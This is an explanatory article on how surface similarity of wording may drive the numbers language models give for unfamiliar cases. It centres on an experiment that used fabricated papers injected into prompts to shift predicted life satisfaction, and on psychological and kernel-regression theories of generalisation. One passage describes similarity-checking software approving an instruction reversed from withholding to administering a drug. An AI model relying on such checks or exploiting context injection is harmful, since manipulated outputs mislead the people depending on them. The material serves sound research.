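# How surface similarity shapes the numbers language models give for unfamiliar cases

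## What it means to judge an unfamiliar case by surface similarity

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text. People often ask them for numbers, such as a rating for an essay, the probability of an event, the time a repair will take, or how satisfied someone with a certain income and state of health is with life. A *numerical judgement* is any number a model gives in answer to a question about a described case. Some cases are *unfamiliar inputs*, meaning that neither the prompt (the text a user supplies) nor, as far as anyone knows, the training data pairs them with a value.

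In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) deliberately built such cases. They gave models fabricated research papers in which people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with their lives. They then asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, the life satisfaction of a person who hears messages from mythical beings, a kind of person the papers never mention. Placing information in the prompt to change a model's answers without retraining it is called *context injection*.

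The hypothesis is that the model treats a new case as similar to a known one because their descriptions read alike, and so gives it a similar number, whether or not the resemblance has any bearing on life satisfaction. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call this "extrapolation based on surface similarity". The first part of the hypothesis is *similarity-based generalisation*, in which a new case gets an average of the values for known cases, with nearer cases counting more. The second part is that nearness means similarity of text. Only the second part is worrying. People who price a house by looking at similar houses also generalise by similarity, and this works well as long as the houses are alike in size and location, not just in how estate agents describe them.

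### How a model arrives at a number

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop in detail. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues used, the software always picks the most probable token.

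The model assigns a probability to each possible score, though the reader sees only one number. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) gives the example of a model that puts probability 0.4 on the score "3" and 0.6 on "4". At temperature zero the answer is 4. Weighting each score by its probability gives 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6, and *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) uses this kind of average to grade the difficulty of texts. The difference matters when looking for the influence of similarity, because resemblance to a familiar case could lower the probability of "4" from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the printed answer. A slight further drop would then change the answer by a whole point.

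Longer numbers take several tokens, but a language model does not necessarily work them out digit by digit. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) fed series of numbers to Llama-2-7B, which writes each digit as a separate token. They trained small auxiliary programs, called probes, to read the model's internal state before it had written any of the next number. The probes got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time. Continuing a series is a different task from judging a person, but the result suggests that the model's representation of its input already contains much of the answer. Similarity between texts could therefore affect the number through that representation.

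Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token that follows depends on that reasoning too, so a model can list the features of a case, do some arithmetic, or note that two cases merely sound alike before it gives a number. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, expect that this could fundamentally change how models judge similarity. The unicorn experiment called for only the number.

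### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The usual measure of what is "nearer as text" starts from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts used in similar ways have embeddings that lie close together. The idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, as spinach is, can guess that it is a leafy green. Embedding models use the same pattern across enormous amounts of text. The model in the unicorn experiment, text-embedding-3-large, turns any passage into 3,072 numbers, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings*.

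A list of numbers also describes an arrow, and *cosine similarity* compares the directions of two arrows *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With two dimensions instead of 3,072, the vectors *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Both have length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so their cosine is 0.8 and the angle between them is about 37 degrees. OpenAI scales all its embeddings to length 1, so their cosine similarity is just their dot product.

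Even crude embeddings capture a good deal about which words are similar. Jurafsky and Martin represent each word by how often it occurs near just three others ("pie", "data" and "computer"). The cosine similarity of "information" is then 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

A researcher can use such a measure to build a *semantic continuum*, a series of statements ordered by embedding similarity between two endpoints. The preprint of the unicorn study, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), lists the full series, which runs from listening to unicorn voices, through messages from mythical beings and four other statements, to having a dinosaur companion.

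### Four ways for two descriptions to be alike

*Lexical similarity* is the degree to which two texts share words. Texts can share nearly all their words and still require opposite answers. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. One original instruction told staff to withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness, and the altered version told them to administer it. The cosine similarity was 0.96, and the software approved the change. Changing only the word order can also change the right answer. "The snake bit the tiger" and "The tiger bit the snake" contain the same words, but the tiger is more likely to need a vet in the first case. *Sentence Smith* (2025) generates sentences with role swaps like this one to test embedding models.

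*Semantic similarity* is closeness of topic or meaning, and two texts can have it even when they share few words. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), for example, pairs "The weather is cold today" with "It is freezing today". Researchers often measure semantic similarity separately from literal overlap. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), which compares job applications with the postings they answer, uses embeddings for meaning and a weighted count of shared words for literal overlap.

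Two texts have *stylistic similarity* when they share register, format and sentence pattern, whatever their content. For example, "Participants who cycled to work reported higher satisfaction (p < 0.01)" and "Samples stored in dry air showed lower corrosion (p < 0.01)" are written in the same style but report unrelated findings.

Another kind of similarity, *relevant similarity*, is likeness in the features that determine the quantity in question. Suppose the quantity is the time an object takes to reach the ground, and the three cases are an apple falling from a branch two metres up, another apple falling from a branch ten metres up, and a piano falling from a window ten metres up. The descriptions of the two apples share a topic and almost every word, but the first apple lands after about 0.6 seconds and the second after about 1.4. The piano also takes about 1.4 seconds because, air resistance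 aside, only the height affects the time. If the question were about damage to the pavement, the two apples would be the similar cases. Relevant similarity always depends on the question, so no general-purpose measure of text can replace it.

Lexical, stylistic and semantic similarity count as *surface similarity* when cases can share them without being similar in relevant ways. Usually, though, cases that share them are also similar in relevant ways. In a demonstration in OpenAI's guide, a standard statistical method predicts a food review's star rating from its embedding with an average error of only 0.39 stars, and people who write similar things about dog food do tend to give it similar ratings. Such a cue becomes a *shortcut* when it predicts the right answer in familiar cases but fails in cases where its usual link to the answer is broken.

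### What an embedding registers

In phrases such as "surface-level semantic similarity", "surface-level" suggests wording, but "semantic" refers to meaning. The two are easy to conflate because the embedding models used to measure similarity respond to both. The preprint attributes the models' behaviour to "surface-level linguistic similarity", yet an embedding model ordered the statements. A model whose answers follow embedding similarity may be reacting to vocabulary, or it may have understood what the sentences are about.

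It is a common complaint that embeddings track topic and miss negation; *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) makes it, for instance. The tests by Frias bear it out only in part. In natural writing, reversing an instruction changes a word or two while restating it faithfully changes nearly all of them, and in all 180 comparisons the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did. Frias then compared reversals and paraphrases that had equal word overlap with the original. Now the two best of nine set-ups could tell them apart, with scores between 0.79 and 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The meaning was in there all along, under a much larger signal from the wording. (The sets were small, ten pairs of each type, and the embedding models ran locally, so OpenAI's was not among them.)

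Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, put the problem in algebra. Suppose an embedding splits cleanly into a part *c* for the feature of interest and a part *z* for everything else, such as topic, style and length. The cosine of two texts is then

$$\frac{c_1\cdot c_2+z_1\cdot z_2}{\sqrt{|c_1|^2+|z_1|^2}\,\sqrt{|c_2|^2+|z_2|^2}}$$

Suppose *c* has length 1 and *z* has length 3 in both texts, and the texts have identical *z* but opposite *c*. The fraction is then (−1 + 9) / 10 = 0.8, even though the two descriptions are as different as possible in the one respect that matters.

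### Between known cases and beyond them

*Interpolation* means estimating a case that lies between known ones, and *extrapolation* means estimating one outside their range. Pataranutaporn and colleagues use both words for what their models do. The statements in the middle of their series call for interpolation by the embedding model's measure, but there is no basis for placing messages from mythical beings between unicorn voices and a dinosaur companion in terms of life satisfaction.

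Averaging by similarity can interpolate between known values but not extrapolate beyond them. Suppose a case at (1, 0) has the value 8, a case at (0, 1) has the value 6, and a new case is at (0.8, 0.6). Its cosines with the two known cases are 0.8 and 0.6, and using these as weights gives an estimate of (0.8 × 8 + 0.6 × 6) / 1.4, or about 7.1. Any positive weights would give an estimate between 6 and 8, even if the right value were 9 or 3. If a new person is far worse off than everyone in the average, the estimate will be too high.

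Errors of that kind have a direction, which distinguishes *misestimation*, a consistent error relative to measured values, from random error. Suppose three people report a life satisfaction of 4, 6 and 8. Estimates of 5, 5 and 8 miss in both directions with no pattern, while estimates of 5, 7 and 9 are all one point too high. Estimates of 5, 6 and 7 have the right average but are systematically wrong, too high at the bottom and too low at the top. In this last pattern, called *compression*, the estimates vary less than the measured values do. Compression is easy to miss when comparing averages. In the preprint, GPT-4o mini's predictions average 6.93 against 7.01 in people's own reports, but their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1.27 against 2.28. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports compression in a much newer model, GPT-5.6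 Luna. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't correct any of these errors, because it only makes a model repeat the same one.

### What would count as evidence

If a model transfers numbers between cases with similar wording, its errors should lean towards the value of the known case whose wording is most like the new one's. Showing this takes cases where the wording and the relevant features suggest different values. The unicorn example doesn't separate the two, because unicorns are mythical beings, and a careful human reader who believed the fabricated papers might well raise the estimate too, by reasoning about the category rather than the phrasing. The apples and the piano would be a better test, since we could check whether the estimate for the high apple is closer to the one for the other apple or the one for the piano.

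Marjieh and colleagues ran a test of this type with numbers. In one example, a compound is needed at 785 parts per million, and the model must choose between a test tube at 685 and one at 791. The number 685 differs from the target by only one digit but is 100 units away, while 791 is 6 units away. Over thousands of such triplets, Llama-3.1-8b chose the number that looked more similar 37% of the time and GPT-4o did so 0.02% of the time. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47% and 0.4%.

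The 47% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that guessed would choose the look-alike half the time. In another of their experiments, where the results are harder to attribute to guessing, six models rated the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. On average, distance in value alone accounted for about 61% of the variation in the ratings, and the number of digit edits needed to turn one number into the other accounted for about 21%. Together they accounted for 73%, so the look of the digits explained some variation that the numbers' values did not.

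## Why similarity might set the number

Decades before language models existed, psychologists were studying how people and animals apply what they have learned to new cases. Several of their theories predict that a judgement changes gradually as a new case becomes less like a known one. The theories explain this change differently, and in some of them it is a sound inference.

### Shepard's law of generalisation

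In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalisation. Someone who learns that one thing has a certain consequence will expect the same of another thing with a probability that falls exponentially with the distance *d* between them:

$$g(d)=e^{-\mu d}$$

The constant μ sets how fast the probability falls with distance. If μ is 0.5, the probability is 0.61 at distance 1, 0.37 at distance 2 and 0.14 at distance 4. The distances come from multidimensional scaling, which uses people's responses to draw a map that places things they treat alike close together. Distance on this map can differ a lot from physical distance.

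Shepard and Kannappan explain the law in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* as the best guess of a learner who knows very little. Suppose a newly found plant turns out to be poisonous. Other plants of its kind will be poisonous too, and on the map they occupy what Shepard calls a consequential region. The learner knows that the region includes this plant, but not its size or where it ends. A plant close by on the map is more likely to fall inside the region than one far away.

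With a map of just one dimension, the exponential is easy to derive. The region is then an interval of some length *s* that contains the known plant. If every position of the interval is equally likely, a new plant at distance *d* falls inside it with probability 1 − *d*/*s*, or never if *d* is greater than *s*. The learner doesn't know *s* and has to average over all lengths. Shepard and Kannappan start from the prior (the beliefs held before any evidence) that assumes least about the size of the region, which here is μe^(−μs). Longer intervals are more likely to contain the known plant, in proportion to their length, so finding one poisonous plant changes these beliefs to μ²se^(−μs). The average is then

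$$\int_d^\infty \left(1-\frac{d}{s}\right)\mu^2 s\,e^{-\mu s}\,ds=e^{-\mu d}$$

Other reasonable priors give nearly the same curve. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) supports the law with judgements from 2,406 people in the US on three sets of natural images.

The law doesn't specify what makes two things close together on the map. Shepard and Kannappan argue that evolution shaped people's maps so that natural kinds form compact regions. A language model acquires its map by learning to predict text, and people who are equally satisfied with their lives won't necessarily be close together on it. But training can change a map. When Shepard and Kannappan repeatedly trained a small simulated network to respond to the same five of twenty stimuli, it later generalised less between that group and the other stimuli.

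Shepard's law gives the probability of a consequence, whereas a numerical judgement is an amount. The simplest way to convert the probability into an amount is to multiply it by the size of the consequence. If a new trait has a 60% chance of sharing an effect of +0.3 points, and otherwise has no effect, its expected effect is +0.18 points.

### Exemplar models and attention

Exemplar models apply the same idea to many known cases at once. In Robert Nosofsky's generalised context model, from 1986, a person remembers individual examples of each category and compares a new item *x* with all of them. The probability of putting the item in category A is its total similarity to the examples of A, divided by its total similarity to all examples:

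$$P(A\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}e^{-c\,d(x,a)}}{\sum_{j}e^{-c\,d(x,j)}},\qquad d(x,j)=\sum_k w_k\,|x_k-j_k|$$

The constant *c* has the same role as μ. Each weight *w* is the share of attention the person gives to one feature, so giving more to one feature leaves less for the rest.

If the examples have values instead of category labels, the same formula gives a weighted average of the values. In the earlier example, the known cases are an apple that falls two metres in 0.6 seconds and a piano that falls ten metres in 1.4 seconds, and the new case is an apple ten metres up. If the differences in object and height each count as 1 and *c* is 5, putting 90% of the attention on height gives an estimate of 1.39 seconds, which is almost right. Putting 90% on the type of object gives 0.61 seconds, and equal attention gives 1 second. All three estimates come from similarity-based generalisation,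 so evidence that a model averages over similar cases does not show whether it uses surface similarity or relevant similarity.

### Answering an easier question

In exemplar models, people use similarity to answer the question they heard. Kahneman and Frederick (2012), in *Representativeness Revisited*, a chapter first published in 2002, propose that people often answer a different question, and they call this attribute substitution. Kahneman (2018), the text of his 2002 Nobel lecture, defines it as judging a related attribute that comes to mind more readily than the one in question, and using the result as the answer.

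His main example is Tom W., a fictitious graduate student who likes order, writes dully and has little sympathy for other people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The description fitted the smaller fields best, with a correlation of −0.65 between resemblance and estimated size. The psychology students had reason to distrust the description, which came from personality tests of dubious validity, so they should have favoured the larger fields. Instead, their likelihood rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the resemblance rankings.

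Kahneman also describes a survey in which college students said how happy they were with their lives in general and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. His explanation is that the dating question brought up students' feelings about their love lives, which they then reported as their overall happiness.

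A language model might do something similar. When a prompt asks how satisfied a person with a dinosaur companion is, the model's answer might depend on how closely that person resembles the unicorn listener in the fabricated papers. The analogy with people is loose, because Kahneman's account involves a quick intuition and a slower, deliberate check that fails to correct it. A model that prints only a number cannot deliberate in writing first.

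Kahneman considers the objection that people like the psychology students understood the question differently. He finds this implausible because educated people are unlikely to think probability and similarity are the same thing. The objection is stronger for a language model that has just been given several fabricated papers. The model may interpret the question as a request to extend the papers' findings to a new case. If so, the user seems to be asking partly about resemblance to the papers.

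### When following similarity is rational

Shepard's derivation is an instance of Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in. The general version needs no map. The reasoner considers various sets of cases that might share the consequence, and the probability that a new case *y* shares it is the total probability of the sets that include *y*:

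$$P(y\text{ shares it}\mid X)=\sum_{h\,\ni\,y}P(h\mid X),\qquad P(h\mid X)\propto\frac{P(h)}{|h|^{n}}$$

*X* is the *n* examples seen so far, *h* is a set that contains all of them, and |*h*| is the number of cases in that set. Dividing by |*h*|ⁿ makes sense if the examples are random picks from the true set. Any particular case has a one in ten chance of being picked from a set of ten and a one in forty chance from a set of forty. The smallest set that fits therefore gains the most support from each example.

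Suppose someone believes the finding that unicorn voices raise life satisfaction, and starts with two equally likely hypotheses about how widely the effect holds. It holds either for 10 kinds of contact with mythical creatures, or for 40 kinds of magical experience that include those 10. After the unicorn example, the narrow hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 and the broad one 0.2. Messages from mythical beings fall under both, so they certainly share the effect, while a magical experience without any creatures has a 20% chance of sharing it. If two more findings also involve mythical creatures, that chance falls to about 1.5% (1 in 65), so this reasoner generalises less widely after seeing more examples of the same sort.

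An averager with fixed weights does the opposite, because each new example near the unicorn voices adds to the weight of their value and pulls the estimates for other cases further towards it. An exemplar model could reproduce the Bayesian pattern if *c* or its attention weights changed as examples accumulated, but its formula doesn't require this.

Which cases count as similar also depends on the hypotheses. If 64 is a healthy reading on some medical scale, 65 is probably healthy too. If 64 is an example of an unknown mathematical rule, 16 is more likely than 65 to be another, because both 16 and 64 are square numbers and powers of two. In *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, Sanjana and Tenenbaum (2002) use two published data sets and a new experiment to argue that this kind of inference explains human generalisation better than traditional models that compute similarity.

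### Weighted averages inside language models

Machine learning has its own version of the similarity-weighted average, called kernel regression. A kernel *K* is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the prediction for a new input *x* is

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,y_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{K(x,x_j)}{K(x,x_1)+\dots+K(x,x_n)}$$

where the *y*ⱼ are the values of the *n* known inputs *x*ⱼ, and each weight *w*ⱼ is that input's share of the total similarity. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, contain a very similar formula. In a step called attention, the network computes a query vector *q* for the current token and a key vector *k* for each token it can draw on. It then takes an average of information from those tokens, with weights proportional to exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *d* is the length of the vectors. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation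 Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes this as kernel regression with an exponential kernel. But attention averages internal vectors, and a large model has many attention steps with other computations in between. The final answer need not be an average of known answers.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for such an average in the answers themselves in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. Their proof assumes that text comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. If so, the ideal Bayesian prediction gets closer to a kernel average as the number of examples grows, so "Bayesian" and "averaging" can describe the same behaviour. Part of the possible error does not shrink as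 examples are added, and this part is larger when the task is less like the training text, so the proof is least informative about unfamiliar inputs.

Han and colleagues then had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, label short film reviews as positive or negative. A transformer has many attention heads, units that each compute their own weights. The researchers used each head's weights to average the labels of the examples in the prompt. For some heads in layers 16 to 21, this average agreed with the model's answer up to 89.2% of the time.

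GPT-J was right 89.6% of the time and the kernel averages up to 86.4% of the time, so they would agree on about 79% of reviews even if their mistakes were unrelated. Their actual agreement is higher, but that may be because some reviews are hard for any method. A kernel average also ignores the order of the examples, whereas language models are sensitive to it, and language models often perform surprisingly well when the example labels are random. Han and colleagues say that their theory explains neither finding.

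*Density estimation with LLMs* (Liu, 2024) comes closer to numerical judgement. In it, LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral estimated the distribution behind a list of numbers. Their estimates resembled those of a statistical method that places a bump over each number and adds the bumps together, but the models' bumps adapted in width and shape. A version of the method with only two adjustable parameters captured much of the models' behaviour. The similarity here is between numbers, though, not descriptions.

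*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) trains kernel regression on artificial linear problems and involves no language model. Its kernel compares whole prompts, so it isn't averaging the examples within a prompt. For real language models, then, the evidence covers short labelled examples and lists of numbers in fairly old systems. The unicorn experiment used prose research papers and asked for a rating, and applying the kernel account there is still a guess.

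### The same gradient from two kinds of reasoner

Imagine seven traits evenly spaced along a line, at positions 1 to 7. A prompt states that trait 1 raises life satisfaction by 0.3 points and that trait 7 lowers it by 0.3 points, and it gives no values for the others. A shallow averager knows nothing about the traits except their positions, and weights each endpoint by exp(−distance/2). At position 3 the weights are e⁻¹ = 0.368 for trait 1 and e⁻² = 0.135 for trait 7, so the estimate is

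$$0.3\times\frac{0.368-0.135}{0.368+0.135}\approx 0.14$$

For any position *x* from 1 to 7, the calculation simplifies to 0.3 × tanh((4 − *x*)/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

A Bayesian reasoner might be sure that the true pattern has no gradient, only a single sharp boundary somewhere along the line. Every trait before the boundary raises satisfaction by 0.3 points, and every trait after it lowers satisfaction by the same amount. The boundary is equally likely to be in any of the six gaps between neighbouring traits. Trait 3 is before the boundary in four of the six possibilities, so the reasoner's estimate for it is (4/6 × 0.3) − (2/6 × 0.3) = 0.10.

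| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow averager | +0.27 | +0.23 | +0.14 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| Bayesian reasoner | +0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 |

The averager and the reasoner both produce a smooth gradient. The small differences between their numbers don't distinguish them, because a reasoner with slightly different beliefs would give exactly the averager's numbers. It only has to think that the boundary is probably near the middle, with a 23% chance for each of the two central gaps, 15% for each of the next two and 7% for each of the outer two. The remaining 10% is doubt about the prompt, split evenly between the possibility that trait 1 lowers satisfaction and the possibility that trait 7 raises it. A smooth gradient in the unicorn experiment would therefore fit both a model that has averaged over text and one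 that has reasoned about which traits belong together.

### Far from every known case

The averager's estimates look odd beyond the ends of the line. At position −5, six steps past trait 1, both endpoints have tiny weights, but the ratio of those weights is the same as at position 1. The estimate is therefore still +0.27, even though the new trait has little in common with either endpoint.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different tendency in earlier and mostly much smaller neural networks. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions tended to move towards a constant. It was often close to the *optimal constant solution*, the single answer that minimises the average training error for a network that has to ignore its input:

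$$f^*_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(f,y_i)$$

Here the *y*ᵢ are the correct answers to the *N* training examples, and ℒ is the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is the squared error, the constant is the mean of the training answers. Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action in an image-labelling task with ten classes. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. Always choosing the same label would score 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the constant prediction is −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining. As the images got noisier, the predictions approached these values, and a program that chose the action with the highest predicted reward abstained more often.

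Kang and colleagues' explanation is based on the size of signals inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. The weights respond strongly to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers, and the constants increasingly determine the output. The researchers calculated the network's output with the signal near the end set to zero, and it was close to the optimal constant solution.

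They found this trend across eight datasets, but only one of them contained text (Amazon reviews), and the network for it was DistilBERT, a small language model. They also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool a network. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) extends the idea to language models that answer questions. When a question is unfamiliar, the models tend to give the kinds of answers they learned to give to unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning, the extra training that follows the main training. For a rating, a model might give whatever number it learned to give when it had little relevant information. This would also produce compression, because estimates for unusual people would move towards the same middling number.

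Averaging by similarity can look like reversion. Embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so a distant case usually lies off to the side of the line between two known cases. A trait 18 steps from trait 1, at right angles to the line, is about 19 steps from trait 7. The two weights are so similar that the averager's estimate falls to +0.07, and it approaches 0 as the distance grows. But this 0 is the average of the two values in the prompt, whereas the constant in reversion comes from training.

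### Observations that would tell the theories apart

Changing the values at the endpoints would distinguish averaging from reversion. With effects of +0.3 and −0.3, an estimate of 0 in the middle could mean that the model has averaged the two findings, or that it has ignored both and given its usual answer. If the effects were +0.6 and +0.2 instead, a model that averages would give +0.4 in the middle and approach +0.4 for distant cases off to the side. A model that gives its usual answer would still give 0.

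Rewording the new case while keeping its facts the same tests whether lexical and stylistic similarity affects the number. If wording the new case more like a known case consistently moves its number towards the known case's number, the model is responding at least partly to wording. A stable number would be less informative, because the model could still be relying on similarity of topic.

The fabricated papers could separate topic from relevant similarity by giving a reason for the effect. For example, they could state that unicorn voices raise life satisfaction by relieving loneliness. Someone who reasons from this should expect a similar benefit for a person who joins a choir, and little benefit for a person who hears mythical beings make threats. A model that follows topic would rate the person who hears threats as more like the unicorn listener than the choir member is. The description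 of the choir would have to avoid words from the papers, because shared words could also lead a model to the right answer.

Adding more examples should also have opposite effects on a Bayesian reasoner and an averager with fixed weights. Three papers about three mythical creatures should make the Bayesian reasoner more confident that the effect is specific to such creatures, and so lower its estimate for other magical experiences, while the averager would raise its estimate. This test works only if the reasoner assumes the papers are a random sample of the traits that have the effect. A reader who thinks the researchers only study mythical creatures would learn nothing about other experiences from two more such papers.

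The design of the Tom W. study would suit a test for attribute substitution. In separate conversations, a model would rate how much each new person resembles the unicorn listener, estimate how satisfied such people usually are, and, after reading the papers, predict that person's satisfaction. The conversations have to be separate because answering one question can change the answer to the next, as the dating question showed. Resemblance and the usual level of satisfaction would have to suggest opposite predictions, and the papers would need to come with a good reason to distrust them. If the predictions still followed resemblance almost perfectly, the model would be making the same error as the psychology students.

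## The experiment with invented life circumstances

Pat Pataranutaporn, Nattavudh Powdthavee, Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok and Pattie Maes published the unicorn experiment in the journal *PNAS* in November 2025, as part of a larger study of how well language models predict life satisfaction. The models exaggerated the importance of education, for example. People often write about education as a mark of success, but it has only a weak link with life satisfaction among people of similar income and health. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were following associations in language. To test this, they made up both the traits and the research about them, so that the models could not repeat what they had read about real people. They preregistered the experiment, filing their plan before analysing the data.

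### From unicorn voices to a dinosaur companion

The experiment had four scenarios with seven statements each. The preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), lists all 28, here slightly shortened:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses origami birds as messengers | Wears only moondust clothes | Drives a laughing car | Listens to unicorn voices daily |
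| 2 | Sends paper animals as living mail | Dresses in stardust | Rides a bicycle that tells funny stories | Hears messages from mythical beings |
| 3 | Arranges talking paper mobiles | Wears garments that shift with emotions | Rides equipment that makes melodies | Detects whispers from fairy friends |
| 4 | Interacts with moving paper sculptures | Has drinks that make you glitter | Owns garden tools that hum | Senses the secrets of legendary beings |
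| 5 | Listens to ceramics that move | Eats fruit that pulses with energy | Tends flower beds that whistle | Befriends creatures that speak riddles |
| 6 | Speaks to house plants | Tastes meals that swirl with new flavours | Raises a plant that sings rock music | Keeps an ancient dragon as a pet |
| 7 | Speaks with household objects | Often eats food that changes colour | Adopts a family of singing mushrooms | Has a dinosaur companion |

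The researchers ordered the statements in each column by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so that meaning changes gradually from statement 1 to statement 7. The fabricated research covered only statements 1 and 7, and the five in between appeared only in the questions.

The columns change unevenly, though. The second jumps from clothing to food and drink between statements 3 and 4. The third has three things to ride or drive, then garden tools, then things that grow. In the fourth, the person hears or senses creatures up to statement 4 and has their company from statement 5 on. One statement describes a real circumstance, since many people talk to their house plants.

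### The fabricated papers and the four arms

OpenAI's o3 model wrote the fabricated papers, which imitate peer-reviewed articles. In these papers, life satisfaction is 0.3 standard deviations higher for people with the trait in statement 1 and 0.3 standard deviations lower for people with the trait in statement 7. The standard deviation in the real survey data is 2.28 points, so each difference is about 0.68 points. That is a large difference, since the researchers compare a shift of 0.4 points to the effect of unemployment or marriage.

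Each prompt gave the gender, age, education, job, health and other details of a real respondent to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values and circumstances. The researchers added one invented trait, such as "has a dinosaur companion", and asked how satisfied this person is with life, from 0 to 10. The trait was a small part of a long description, and the rest included plenty of ordinary reasons for an answer of 6 or 8.

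The researchers tested Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The experiment had four arms, or versions:

- **Control:** the prompt contained no research.
- **Placebo:** the prompt contained three fabricated papers about other invented traits, which never came up in the questions.
- **Original:** the prompt contained the placebo papers and the papers about statements 1 and 7.
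- **Reversed:** the prompt contained the same papers as in the original arm, but with the two effects swapped.

To compare the arms, the researchers fitted this regression:

$$LS_i=\alpha+\beta_1\,\text{Treatment}_i+\beta_2\,\text{Condition}_i+\beta_3\,(\text{Treatment}_i\times\text{Condition}_i)+\gamma+\varepsilon_i$$

*LS* is the predicted life satisfaction for profile *i*. Treatment is 1 in the arm with the papers and 0 in the comparison arm, and Condition is the number of the statement. γ accounts for average differences between the four scenarios, and ε is the residual.

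The result that matters is the gap between the arms at each statement. If people with a pet dragon average 6.9 without the papers and 6.6 with them, the gap is −0.3. This comparison removes any effect that the pet dragon alone has on the answer. With the usual coding of categories, β₁ is the gap at the first statement, and the gap at any later statement is β₁ plus the β₃ for that statement.

The cosine similarities determined only the order of the statements and don't appear in the regression equation. The regression can therefore show that the gap changes along the series, but not that it changes most where the embeddings differ most.

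### What each model did

GPT-4o mini's and Gemma 3 27B's predictions shifted clearly and smoothly from statement 1 to statement 7, including at the five statements the papers did not cover. LLaMA 3.3 70B had a shallower and noisier gradient. Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions moved in the same direction, but the researchers could not distinguish its gradient from the control arm's. Swapping the effects in the papers reversed the gradient in all four models. The placebo papers produced no gradient.

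An average can change smoothly even when individual answers jump. If a model answers in whole numbers, an average gap of 0.2 could mean that one person in five moved by a full point and the others did not move.

It is unclear how many prompts the researchers used. They report 2,800 per model in their results but 8,400 in their methods, calculated as 4 scenarios × 7 statements × 300 profiles. In the preprint, the 2,800 comes from 400 prompts for each of the seven statements, but this apparently covers only one scenario, so all four would total 11,200.

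The main results hardly depend on whether each arm had 1,200 prompts per statement (8,400 divided by seven) or 400. Claude's predictions for the survey respondents have a standard deviation of 1.36. If the arms were independent samples with that spread, the 95% margin of error for a gap between them would be about 0.11 points with 1,200 prompts and about 0.19 with 400. The true margins are probably narrower because the arms used the same profiles. In either case, the experiment could easily have detected a shift of 0.68 points.

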